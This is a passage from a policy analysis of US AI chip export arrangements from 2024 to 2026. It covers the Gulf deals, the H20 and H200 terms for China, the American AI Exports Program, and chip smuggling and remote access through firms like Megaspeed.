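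Critics worried more generally that the Emiratis could end up renting the computing power to Beijing, as Mattone (2026) summarized in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reported that Talal Al Kaissi, the head of Core42, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the new status would strengthen AI security. Both sides could be right, since a company that depends on American chips has a strong interest in keeping Chinese customers out, but without published terms nobody outside the two governments can tell what happens if it lets them in.

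### Chips on paper and chips in buildings

By late 2026 the UAE had been promised a five-gigawatt campus and, reportedly, 500,000 chips a year. It had also received a license for 35,000 chips and, later, permission for a few named buyers to import without a limit. None of the official announcements gives the number of chips delivered, so construction is the best available indication of progress. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in October 2026 that G42 expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster, to start operating that year. Those 200 megawatts are 4 percent of the capacity planned for the whole campus.

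Humain also added a plan for 84 megawatts of AI computing to its Nvidia deal. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of those megawatts were for an American customer whom Humain did not name.

Qatar waited longest for a deal. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for it through 2028, under what the department now calls an "SI Partnership" (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", its current term for AI). According to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 chips would go to QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centers that American companies run in Qatar. The deal has requirements on physical access, remote access and customer checks, but the department did not publish them. BIS will monitor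 compliance.

The announcement also counted chips, whereas the Diffusion Rule had counted computing power. If Qatar bought 300,000 H100s, it would get six times the computing power allowed under the old country limit. The same number of GB300s would provide 23 times the limit, and chips released in 2028 would provide even more. Qatar therefore has good reason to delay some of its purchases. The written agreement may name particular models or cap their total performance, but the announcement does not.

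Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) added the 300,000 chips for Qatar to the more than 200,000 that Nvidia's partners plan to use in Israel by 2030. The first number is the most a government will authorize and the second is a company's sales plan, so the total is a poor guide to either authorizations or sales.

### Selling the H20 to China

While the Gulf states sought Nvidia's best chips, Nvidia was negotiating with Washington to sell weaker ones to China. It had designed the H20 to fall below the 2023 export limits. The US government began requiring a license to export the H20 anyway in April 2025, but told Nvidia in July that it would grant licenses.

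In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chips sold to China under license. He said he had first asked for 20 percent. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

Giving the government a share of revenue does not keep chips from a military laboratory, and the government earns more when the exporter sells more. The arrangement is also legally questionable because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

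### The H200 and the policy of January 2026

The H200 is a much stronger chip. It has more memory than the H100 but the same processor, so its TPP is also about 15,800. After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the terms on January 15, 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). They are the most detailed published terms of any deal since the Diffusion Rule.

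To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have set the TPP limit to include AMD's MI325X, its other example, which has a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 at about 36,000, are well above that limit.

For each product, an exporter may send China and Macau no more than 50 percent of the computing power it has shipped to American customers since the product first went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China, even if some of those American sales were years old. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans. The promise about factory capacity is hard to check because Nvidia does not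 own the factories and nobody can observe what they would have made instead.

Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample of each batch. This is a good way to catch mislabeled chips, but they were never the main concern about the H200.

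The buyer must have procedures to keep military, intelligence and weapons users away from the chips, including users who connect remotely. The exporter collects a description of these procedures and of the building's physical security, and gives BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. A buyer that rents out computing power must promise not to give model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba distributes many of its models by publishing them. Read literally, this condition would stop it from publishing a model that it trained on H200s, a case BIS did not discuss.

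Most of this information reaches BIS as paperwork from the exporter, who gets it from the Chinese buyer. BIS promised to "routinely confirm" the relevant facts by methods it thought appropriate. It can call the laboratory or check sales records in the United States, but it would need Beijing's cooperation to inspect a data center in China.

The testing requirement probably also serves to bring the H200 into the United States so that the government can collect a tariff on it. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, but BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States and still presumes denial for chips that go to China directly from another country. The chips must therefore enter the United States first, where they are subject to a 25 percent tariff (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The government's share is larger than the 15 percent on the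 H20, and it takes the form of an import duty, which the Constitution allows.

### Where the China sales stand

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

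Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in mid-July, six months after the policy took effect. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, after China granted import licenses case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

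Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended October 25. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the US government would have collected about $600 million. But on November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

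According to a Reuters account carried by AsiaOne, Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Reuters had also reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China would not let them in on a large scale, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. That stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would cover only 96,000 chips at $25,000 each, roughly what an H100 cost. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the reported number is too high.

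The Chinese companies evidently thought the chips were worth the price, even with the tariff and paperwork. Their government decided otherwise for them because, in its view, buying American chips would also slow China's own chip industry. BIS had written conditions for the companies but had nothing to offer the government that controlled the imports.

### The deals compared

| Deal | Good supplied | Main obligations | Kind of obligation | Who checks | Penalty |
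|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Investment and licensed chips | Leave Chinese holdings, remove Huawei equipment, protect the technology | Security and political | Microsoft and US officials | Arbitration, refusal of licenses |
| UAE campus, May 2025 | Chips for up to 5 gigawatts | Prevent diversion, screen customers, match investment in the US | Security and commercial | Both governments | None published |
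| G42 and Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s each | Unpublished security and reporting terms | Security | BIS | None published |
| UAE list, July 2026 | Chips without a license | G42 and Core42 become US companies or reapply | Commercial and political | Commerce Department | Exemption expires |
| Qatar, November 2026 | Up to 300,000 chips | Control physical and remote access, screen customers | Security | BIS | None published |
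| H20 for China, 2025 | Licensed H20s | Pay 15 percent of revenue | Commercial | US government | None published |
| H200 for China, 2026 | Licensed H200s | Volume cap, testing, customer checks, 25 percent tariff | Security and commercial | Exporter, laboratory and BIS | Denial of licenses, ordinary export penalties |

No deal in the table has a published term requiring developers to test their models. The H200 policy restricts who may receive model weights, but the restriction does not depend on the model's capabilities.

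### What bargaining won

The case for bargaining is that a negotiator can ask each buyer for what it is best able to give. BIS could hardly have written a regulation requiring 120 countries to finance American data centers, and most of them, unlike the UAE, could not have afforded it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubted that Washington could manage dozens of such deals, but they still wanted it to "drive a hard bargain" with the Gulf states and make them stop investing in China's AI and chip industries.

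The 2024 deal did best on that measure. G42 broke with China in exchange for chips, and intelligence officials could at least partly observe the break. The published terms of the later deals contain no comparable demand concerning China, although the unpublished terms may.

The investment totals are larger but are weaker evidence of what the United States gained by allowing the chip sales. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) described the UAE's $1.4 trillion as "previously committed", so the UAE had pledged it before the campus deal. Some of the money would presumably have come to the United States anyway, since Gulf funds have to invest somewhere and American technology companies had been profitable investments. The matching data centers are the clearest commercial gain, because the White House tied their size directly to the capacity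 in the UAE.

The Gulf states were also unusually good customers to bargain with because they had money, energy and few alternatives at that scale. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, November 2026) described the region's plans as a huge bet on Nvidia. Success in bargaining with the Gulf states therefore does not show that the same method would work with India or Brazil.

Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) also argues that the November 2025 approvals set a regulatory precedent for AI cooperation. Qatar's deal a year later looks similar, with an allocation for a national company and promises about security. But a precedent is less useful to buyers who can't see its full terms. A company in Kuwait that wanted the same treatment as Humain could find out how many chips Humain got, but not what it had to do in return.

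### Slow, but slow for whom?

The waiting times support the complaint about speed, with some qualifications. The UAE waited 188 days from the unveiling of the campus to G42's license, and Saudi Arabia waited about as long. Qatar waited 18 months from Trump's visit in May 2025. Nobody ever went through the Diffusion Rule's process for deciding on trusted companies, so its much shorter 30-day limit was never tested.

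It is also unclear how much harm the delays did. G42 expected to open the first 200 megawatts of its campus in 2026, so it could not have switched on 35,000 GB300s there in the summer of 2025. The 2024 delay probably hurt Microsoft more, because it had already signed a deal and had customers waiting. Washington acted fairly quickly on the H200 once Trump had decided, and Beijing caused most of the later delay.

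These were a handful of deals with rich governments that had the president's attention. A medium-sized company in Kazakhstan, for example, can't raise its application during a state visit. The UAE's July 2026 list, with its 30-day limit and named recipients, suggests that even BIS found individual licenses too burdensome for a regular customer. BIS estimated that the change would eliminate about 50 applications a year, saving $950 worth of time spent filling in forms. The main saving is presumably the months of negotiation behind each application.

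The complaint about secrecy is the best supported. The governments published the sums of money and most of the chip totals, but described the security terms mainly as "rigorous". They can have good reasons to keep a data center's defenses confidential, but they have less reason to conceal how often the operator must report, who inspects it and what happens after a violation. BIS had already published all of these terms for trusted companies.

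It is harder to say whether money crowded out security, because the unpublished terms could be strict. The H200 policy is the only case in which both the payment and the security conditions are public. BIS wrote real security conditions for it, but they rely heavily on certificates from a seller who wants the sale and a buyer whom BIS cannot easily visit. Customs officers, by contrast, can collect the 25 percent on every chip that comes through the port.

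## The full-stack export program, July 2025 to December 2026

While BIS negotiated over chips with the Gulf states and China, the International Trade Administration (ITA), in the same department, was preparing to promote them. The ITA helps American companies sell abroad. In 2026 it invited groups of companies to assemble complete AI systems, from chips to finished applications, so that American officials could recommend the approved ones to foreign buyers. The department named this the American AI Exports Program, and by November 2026 was calling it the American SI Exports Program.

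### The order of July 2025

The idea for the program comes from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the plan called on the Commerce and State Departments to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for allies. A stack is the set of technologies that an AI service needs, from the chips to the applications people use.

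President Trump put the idea into effect on July 23, 2025, by signing Executive Order 14320 on exports of the American AI stack. Commerce summarized it in the Federal Register that October. The order's stated policy was to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Each package had to include five layers:

1. Hardware, including chips, servers, data center storage, cloud services and networking
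2. Systems for moving and labeling data
3. AI models
4. Security and cybersecurity measures for the models
5. Applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or farming

The administration had a plausible commercial reason to sell all five together. A ministry that buys bare servers can run Chinese models on them. If it buys a working system for reading X-rays, its hospitals connect their records to the system and train their staff to use it, which makes changing suppliers expensive. Complete systems also suit buyers who don't have the engineers to assemble their own.

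Biden's officials had also wanted the world's AI to run on American technology, but they offered more chips to buyers who took on security duties, while Trump's order offered government support to American sellers. In the buyer's test, *V* − *C* ≥ *O*, the order was meant to raise *V*, the value of the American offer, without changing the conditions attached to it.

### Sixteen months from order to menu

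The order gave Commerce 90 days to establish the program. *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, by the law firm Baker Botts, dates the launch to October 21, 2025, the 90th day. Companies could not apply yet. Within a week ITA published a request for information with 28 questions about how the program should work.

Some of ITA's questions led to rules in April 2026. ITA had asked whether each group of companies should have a leader, and when a group should admit a foreign country's "national champion". It had also asked whether to create a "trusted partner" program, and how a foreign country would qualify before buying a package. That program would have set a condition on buyers, a little like the trusted-company status in the Diffusion Rule, but ITA left it out of the April rules. A press release from March, the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces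 New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), had mentioned "trusted foreign buyers" without explaining how a buyer would qualify.

The public sent 238 comments. The International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* page shows that Commerce extended the comment period in November at industry's request. SEMI, the chip industry's association, filed its response on December 13, two weeks after the original deadline. By March, the rollout had suffered delays and some confusion, according to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026).

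ITA added to the confusion with the March press release, in which it announced that the coming call for proposals would cover two kinds of consortium. "Pre-set" consortia would offer all five layers on a standing basis, and "on-demand" ones would form around a single deal and supply only the layers it needed. The call that opened on April 1 covered only pre-set consortia, and ITA left on-demand ones to a later notice. Commerce eventually chose November 30 as the opening date for on-demand applications. The on-demand option also fits poorly with the executive order, which required every proposal to include a full-stack package.

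Companies submitted 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). Commerce had intended to check each one for completeness within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days. On that schedule, it would have decided on an application filed on the last day by about September 19. It named the first 33 packages on November 16, eight weeks later. Commerce may have asked applicants for clarifications, which would have delayed the start of the 60 days.

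### Who may lead and who may join

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules for pre-set consortia. Each consortium has one "anchor member", which files the proposal and represents the other members in dealings with the Commerce Department. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States, and the American subsidiary of a foreign group does not qualify. It must also affirm that it has experience selling abroad and can manage delivery in several countries.

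Otherwise companies can organize themselves as they like. The largest supplier of each layer, by value, must be a member, but one company may supply several layers and there is no minimum number of members. Under a literal reading of the rules, a large enough company could be a consortium by itself. ITA counts cloud services as part of the hardware layer, so if a cloud contract is worth more than the chips a customer buys directly, the cloud company has to join and the chip company doesn't.

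Foreign companies may be members too. For data, security and applications, ITA excludes only companies based in, or majority-owned from, a "country of concern", a term from the 2026 defense authorization act that covers China. An Israeli cybersecurity firm or a Japanese maker of hospital software could join a package for almost any market. So could a firm 49 percent owned by a Chinese investor, unless Commerce rejected the package on national security grounds. Under the Diffusion Rule, a trusted company would have had to report much smaller Chinese stakes.

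Consortia also may not use subcontractors or local partners from countries of concern. But ITA does not ask for the names of subcontractors and local partners outside the consortium, unless it needs them to work out how much of the hardware is American. So Commerce depends on the consortium to check most of the companies doing the installation and maintenance.

Stricter rules apply to the main hardware supplier and the owner of the model. ITA allows a foreign company to fill either role only in exceptional cases, as a "National Champion Enterprise", and only in packages for its home country. The Commerce Secretary must first find that its participation advances the American national interest. The French developer Mistral, for example, could supply a closed model for a package sold in France, but not for one sold in Senegal. This lets a government that wants a domestic AI industry have a local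 company in an American package without Washington promoting that company's exports.

### Fifty-one percent American hardware

ITA presumes that a package has enough American content if the consortium shows, "through reasonable efforts", that at least 51 percent of the hardware layer's value is American. It defines American content as value from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services.

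This could be hard to achieve for AI hardware, because the most valuable part is usually a chip from a factory in Taiwan. Suppose a consortium offers $70 million of AI servers with 40 percent American content, and $30 million of networking and storage equipment with 80 percent. The American share of the whole is:

(70 × 0.40 + 30 × 0.80) ÷ 100 = 52 percent

The package narrowly passes. If the servers had 35 percent American content, the total would be 48.5 percent and the package would fail. The result can therefore depend on how much of an Nvidia chip's price counts as American. ITA's definition is about manufacturing, and it is unclear from the call whether Nvidia's design work in California counts.

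The 51 percent threshold is also flexible. ITA treats it as a requirement with an exception for national champions in one passage, but says in another that missing it does not automatically disqualify a package and that trying to meet it does not guarantee approval. If Commerce learns later that the hardware has less American content than promised, it "may contact the proposer to request adjustments".

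The program does not exclude all Chinese hardware. The consortium must disclose any product or service in the hardware layer from a company in a country of concern. Such companies cannot be members or subcontractors, so the disclosure would presumably apply to ordinary suppliers, such as a Chinese maker of cooling equipment. ITA requires only a description, and Commerce can then decide whether to object, whereas BIS would have made trusted companies replace Chinese networking equipment.

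### Open and closed models

A model qualifies if Americans own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns it, and no country of concern owns or controls that company. ITA relaxes the first condition for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A South Korean open-weight model, for example, qualifies if an American-owned company installs, adapts, secures and supports it.

ITA excludes all Chinese open models, so a consortium presumably could not train a DeepSeek model a little further in the United States and sell it as American. CSIS had worried that the Diffusion Rule would push Tier 2 countries toward Chinese open models. The program offers these countries an alternative with professional support, which ministries often need more than the model itself. The program doesn't stop them from running Chinese models on the servers they buy.

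### Security on paper

The anchor must describe the package's privacy and security measures and the American cybersecurity standards they would meet. It may use a comparable framework if that suits the target market better. ITA gives two examples of American standards, both from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Cybersecurity Framework is a general guide to managing cyber risk. Special Publication 800-53B sorts several hundred detailed controls into low, moderate and high baselines.

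ITA did not choose a baseline. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS required trusted companies to meet FedRAMP High, which builds on the high baseline, and also to have guards, alarms, inventories and annual outside assessments. The ITA call has no equivalent of these.

The consortium also has to describe its program for complying with export controls, and identify any goods, destinations, users or technical features that might raise a national security problem. A pre-set consortium may not have a customer yet, so ITA accepts this information without the customer's name. This is sensible for a catalog, but it means Commerce approves a package before anyone knows who will run the data center, whereas BIS would have examined the operator first.

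### How Commerce decides

The National AI Center receives the proposals. Like the program, it changed its name in 2026, and the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) page describes it as the main national gateway for exporting this technology. Once a proposal arrives, Commerce consults the Departments of State, War (the administration's name for Defense) and Energy and the White House science office.

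Reviewers consider whether a proposal follows the rules, how much it would advance the executive order's goals, what national security risks it carries and how good its cybersecurity is. Commerce does not give these factors fixed weights or rank proposals against each other, and it set no limit on the number of packages. Commerce designates a proposal if it finds the proposal to be in the national interest. A group whose proposal fails can revise it and try again.

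Each proposal must name at least one target country or region and the foreign competitors there. ITA wrote that the best cases would usually be markets with proven demand, where American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between technology from the United States and from a country of concern. But it kept the option of designating packages for any foreign market.

The Commerce Secretary makes the final decision. The other departments can only advise, though under the Diffusion Rule each could have blocked a trusted company's application. Giving the Secretary the final say is easier to defend in this program than it would be for a license, because BIS still decides separately whether restricted chips may be exported.

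### What designation brings

A designated package goes on what ITA calls a menu, which American officials show to foreign governments and companies. ITA promises each package "one or more" of four benefits, if officials think the benefit serves American interests:

- Introductions to foreign officials and support in bidding for contracts
- Presentation at the program's events
- Priority in dealing with export controls, including review of license applications
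- Priority in referrals for federal financing

The financing could be the most valuable of these. In its 2025 request for information, Commerce listed the tools covered by the executive order, including direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, feasibility studies and political risk insurance, which pays out if, for example, a host government seizes a data center. In a country where banks charge high interest, a loan guarantee could determine whether anyone builds the data center.

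ITA promises less than the order does, however. Commerce summarized the order as giving designated packages "priority access" to federal financing, but under the call, ITA only gives priority to passing financing requests on to lending agencies, each of which applies its own standards. ITA also does not guarantee a license, a buyer or any particular form of advocacy, and it can support companies outside the program. Members get no immunity from antitrust law, so competitors in the same consortium have to be careful about how they set prices.

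Designation does not waive any export control. Priority review may move an application up the queue, but BIS applies the same test. It also helps only where a license is necessary, and after the Diffusion Rule's withdrawal, chip exports to most countries did not need one. Priority review would not help a data center in Kenya, for example, but it might have saved months for one in Kazakhstan, where a license was required.

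The Bureau of Industry and Security made priority review more valuable three days after Commerce named the 33 packages. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempted chips for American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements, so priority review in those five countries mainly helps packages in which a local company owns the hardware.

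### Who carries the obligations

| Obligation | Who carries it | Kind of obligation | How Commerce can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| American anchor and model owner | Seller | Commercial and security | Ownership information in the proposal |
| 51 percent American hardware | Seller | Commercial | The consortium's own calculation |
| No partners from countries of concern | Seller | Security and commercial | Ownership information, mainly for members |
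| Privacy and cybersecurity measures | Seller | Security | A description in the proposal |
| Compliance with export controls | Seller, and buyer if a license has conditions | Security | BIS's ordinary powers |

The program itself puts no obligation on the buying country. A government can buy a package from the menu without tightening its export controls, removing Chinese equipment or admitting inspectors. A license or a separate agreement like those in the Gulf might require some of these things, but buyers without a package would face the same terms.

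The program offers sellers government support if they meet certain conditions, which makes it a mild form of conditioned access. Its checks and penalties are weak. ITA published no schedule of audits or regular reports for designated companies and no procedure for withdrawing a designation, though the guidance it sends to successful applicants may include some of these.

Stricter terms might not have worked, because a company that Commerce turns down, or that never applies, can still export whatever the law allows. If designation is worth $5 million to a company in introductions and faster paperwork, the company will not spend $20 million moving production to the United States to reach 51 percent. It will apply if its hardware is already American enough, or if it expects Commerce to be flexible. Large, reliable loans would give ITA more power to ask for changes, but ITA has not promised any.

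None of the obligations concerns safety. The security layer protects models and systems against attackers, but ITA does not require anyone to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, or how often it makes mistakes in the job the consortium is selling it for. The call's examples of applications include healthcare, law and defense, where mistakes can be serious. Commerce may consider "other risk-mitigation considerations" when it judges a proposal, so a reviewer could ask about testing, but applicants have no published standard to meet. ITA did not list NIST's separate framework for managing AI risks among its examples.

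### The 33 packages

The 33 consortia have 19 anchors because several companies lead more than one, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). The anchors include Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, the data company Snowflake and the customer-management software company Salesforce. None of these five is mainly a chip company. The rules require an anchor to have experience abroad and the ability to deliver, but allow it to leave the hardware to others.

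The 33 are 42 percent of the 78 applications. The final acceptance rate may differ, since Commerce set no limit on the number of packages and can add more.

A "full-stack" package can consist of cloud services and software rather than a shipment of chips, as Salesforce's does. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes its main parts. Hyperforce, the company's cloud architecture, runs on American infrastructure and provides the computing. Informatica, its data management business, tracks the customer's data and controls how people use it. Agentforce, the top layer, is a platform for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. The agents can run on Salesforce's own xGen models or on other companies' models.

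Kendall Collins, who runs Salesforce's government cloud business, is leading the bid. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Salesforce presented the package as a way to modernize government services and business operations. For instance, a tax office might use it to have an AI agent answer routine questions from the office's records.

A foreign tax office could probably use much of this over the internet without importing advanced chips. It would then need no chip license, so priority review would not help Salesforce, which would benefit mainly from introductions and the government's endorsement. Priority review and financing would matter much more to a consortium that wants to build a data center in Saudi Arabia, although both consortia have the same designation.

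### Would these deals happen anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, criticized the program on June 11, while companies were still preparing their applications. They argued that the administration should treat it as economic statecraft, meaning the use of trade and finance for foreign policy goals. They warned that it could instead end up approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. A year earlier, Winter-Levy and Phillips-Robins had written about using chip exports as leverage.

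The best argument for the program is that a federal loan can win over a buyer without removing any security conditions. Under the buyer's test, the company in the earlier example would choose a Chinese offer worth 85 over American chips, which are worth 80 to it after it complies with the conditions. A loan on easy terms, worth 10 to the company, would raise the value of the American offer to 90, and the company would buy American.

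But if the Chinese offer is worth only 60, the company would have bought American even without the loan, so the government gets nothing for its 10 unless it asks for something. It could ask for a lot, because the company would now accept conditions that reduce the offer's value to it by up to 50, compared with 40 without the loan. Under the program, Washington provides the help and asks the buyer for nothing in return.

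Several of ITA's rules make the second case more likely. ITA requires anchors to have experience abroad, which favors companies that already export. Salesforce says its technology supports government work in more than 30 countries, so some foreign ministries would presumably have considered its new products without an American diplomat's introduction. ITA wants applicants to show how their package would compete with Chinese technology, but Commerce can also approve one for a market where no Chinese company has much chance. There is also no limit on how many companies can get priority, and it becomes less valuable to each as more of them get it.

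Commerce could also help exporters before the program existed. In November 2025, four months before ITA opened the call, Commerce announced $20 billion in commercial deals with Saudi Arabia. Companies outside the program can still get help from its commercial officers and its Advocacy Center, which supports American bidders for foreign government contracts.

### The case for promotion

The administration made its case for the program in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026), published when applications opened. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that promoting the full stack would strengthen the economy and national security and bring allies closer. William Kimmitt, who heads the agency, cited American jobs as another benefit and hoped that the next generation of AI infrastructure would be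 built on American "technology, standards, and values". SEMI described the program's purpose as connecting American firms with foreign buyers and supporting their consortia with the government's export promotion tools.

A good answer to Winter-Levy and Tawil is that a deal that would have happened anyway may still be worth bringing forward. In 2025 China had few AI chips to spare, but CSIS thought the technical gap might narrow later. If an American introduction gets a hospital network to sign in 2027 instead of 2029, the hospitals may have connected their records and trained their staff before a Chinese company can make a serious offer. The program could then change the outcome even though the first sale was likely without it.

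Designation also commits no public money, and the companies pay for their own proposals. The government therefore loses little if the program only arranges some meetings that would have taken place anyway.

The larger harm may be to Washington's bargaining position. Officials who have spent a year urging a ministry to buy American servers are less convincing when they threaten to withhold the next delivery. The Commerce Department now contains both ITA, whose success depends on more exports, and BIS, whose job is to refuse some of them. Governments often combine these roles, and the two agencies can work together. For example, BIS could speed up its review of packages with better security. But ITA promises priority to any designated package, regardless of how far its security exceeds the minimum.

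Buyers may also notice a tension in the administration's offer. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised to share a "sovereign AI stack" with the world, and in the next sentence spoke of making America the "indispensable engine" of AI for its partners. For a government, sovereignty usually means that it can keep its systems running after a quarrel with the supplier. Egan had already noted a demand for this independence among close allies. A package with local partners and an open model could meet part of that demand, since the buyer would keep a copy of the model whatever happened, but a service that runs in an American company's cloud would meet much less of it.

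### From the menu to a sale

The November reports on the 33 packages do not mention a completed sale, and the Free Press Journal points out that selection is not an export contract. The lack of reported sales is little evidence about demand, because Commerce had only just published its list, and a government that saw it in mid-November could hardly have approved a budget and signed a contract by early December.

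A week after the designations, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced its agreement with Qatar covering chips worth tens of billions of dollars, but did not describe it as a sale under the program. Qatar's chips come with security requirements that BIS will monitor, whereas a package on the menu has no conditions for the buyer until a license or a separate agreement adds them.

The on-demand option may lead to sales sooner, since each application concerns a particular deal. In March, ITA described on-demand consortia as a response to opportunities that the program itself had identified. The program will be useful if American officials find foreign buyers and companies then form groups to serve them. But if companies mostly bring deals they have already negotiated, it will be doing what Winter-Levy and Tawil warned about.

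## Smuggling, remote computing and the November 2026 rule

While the Commerce Department was preparing its menu of AI packages, Chinese companies were getting American computing power without accepting American conditions. One way was to divert chips through a country with easier access to them, which was already illegal. The other was remote access, in which a company in Beijing rents chips in a data center in, say, Malaysia and uses them over a network. This was mostly legal until November 19, 2026, when a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect.

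### Chips that move on

A seller can check a customer's owners, address and electricity supply before shipping. But the servers may be moved a month later, and the seller won't know unless somebody visits the site. Smugglers therefore depend more on finding a first buyer who can pass these checks than on finding a secret route.

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Prosecutors still have to prove the charges. The alleged amount is more than six times the $390 million in the Singapore case that Anthropic cited in 2025, and slightly more than Nvidia earned from licensed chip sales to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

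At $25,000 per H100, $2.5 billion would buy 100,000 chips, twice what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a Tier 2 country over three years. The real number must be lower because a server's price also covers memory, networking and other parts. If chips made up half the value, the number would be 50,000.

Estimating the national total from court cases involves the same difficulty. An analyst has to guess which chips were in the crates, and also what share of all smuggling the police have found. Adding up the cases gives a minimum if the charges are true, but little indication of the maximum. Records of what Chinese buyers have obtained are another source, though they are better evidence of who has the chips than of how many there are. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports on purchases by universities that Washington had tried to cut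 off.

### Chips that stay where they are

BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export meant shipping hardware or transferring software or technology, and a Chinese developer could rent and use H100s in Malaysia without receiving any of these. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS warned cloud companies about customers who trained models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but it did not restrict ordinary commercial training.

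The rental market grew large. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate it in Southeast Asia. CSIS had expected ByteDance alone to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027, which could run almost 450,000 H100s at about 1,400 watts each. Much of that capacity might power other equipment, but a quarter of it could still run more chips than the $2.5 billion case could have involved.

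Renting also weakened the terms that BIS set in January 2026 for selling the H200 to China. A Chinese company that could rent newer chips in Malaysia without the tariff or the paperwork had little reason to accept those terms. In the buyer's test, rented computing was part of the outside option, and it ran on American chips.

A rented chip worries the US government less than a smuggled one. The operator can cut the customer off, can see roughly how much computing the customer uses, and still has the hardware when the contract ends. But the customer can train a model, download the weights, and then no longer depend on the operator.

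### Megaspeed

The best-known suspect is Megaspeed International, a data center company based in Singapore. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) shows a large site that the company was building in Kota Tinggi, Malaysia, in October 2026. Megaspeed reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

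Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* summarizes a timeline published by the Commerce and Justice Departments. The departments noticed "suspicious activity" in 2024 and feared that chips had gone to restricted destinations. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month. American officials later inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who left the company that August. The Justice Department then took the lead. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) describes the department's inquiry as a criminal investigation into potential export violations.

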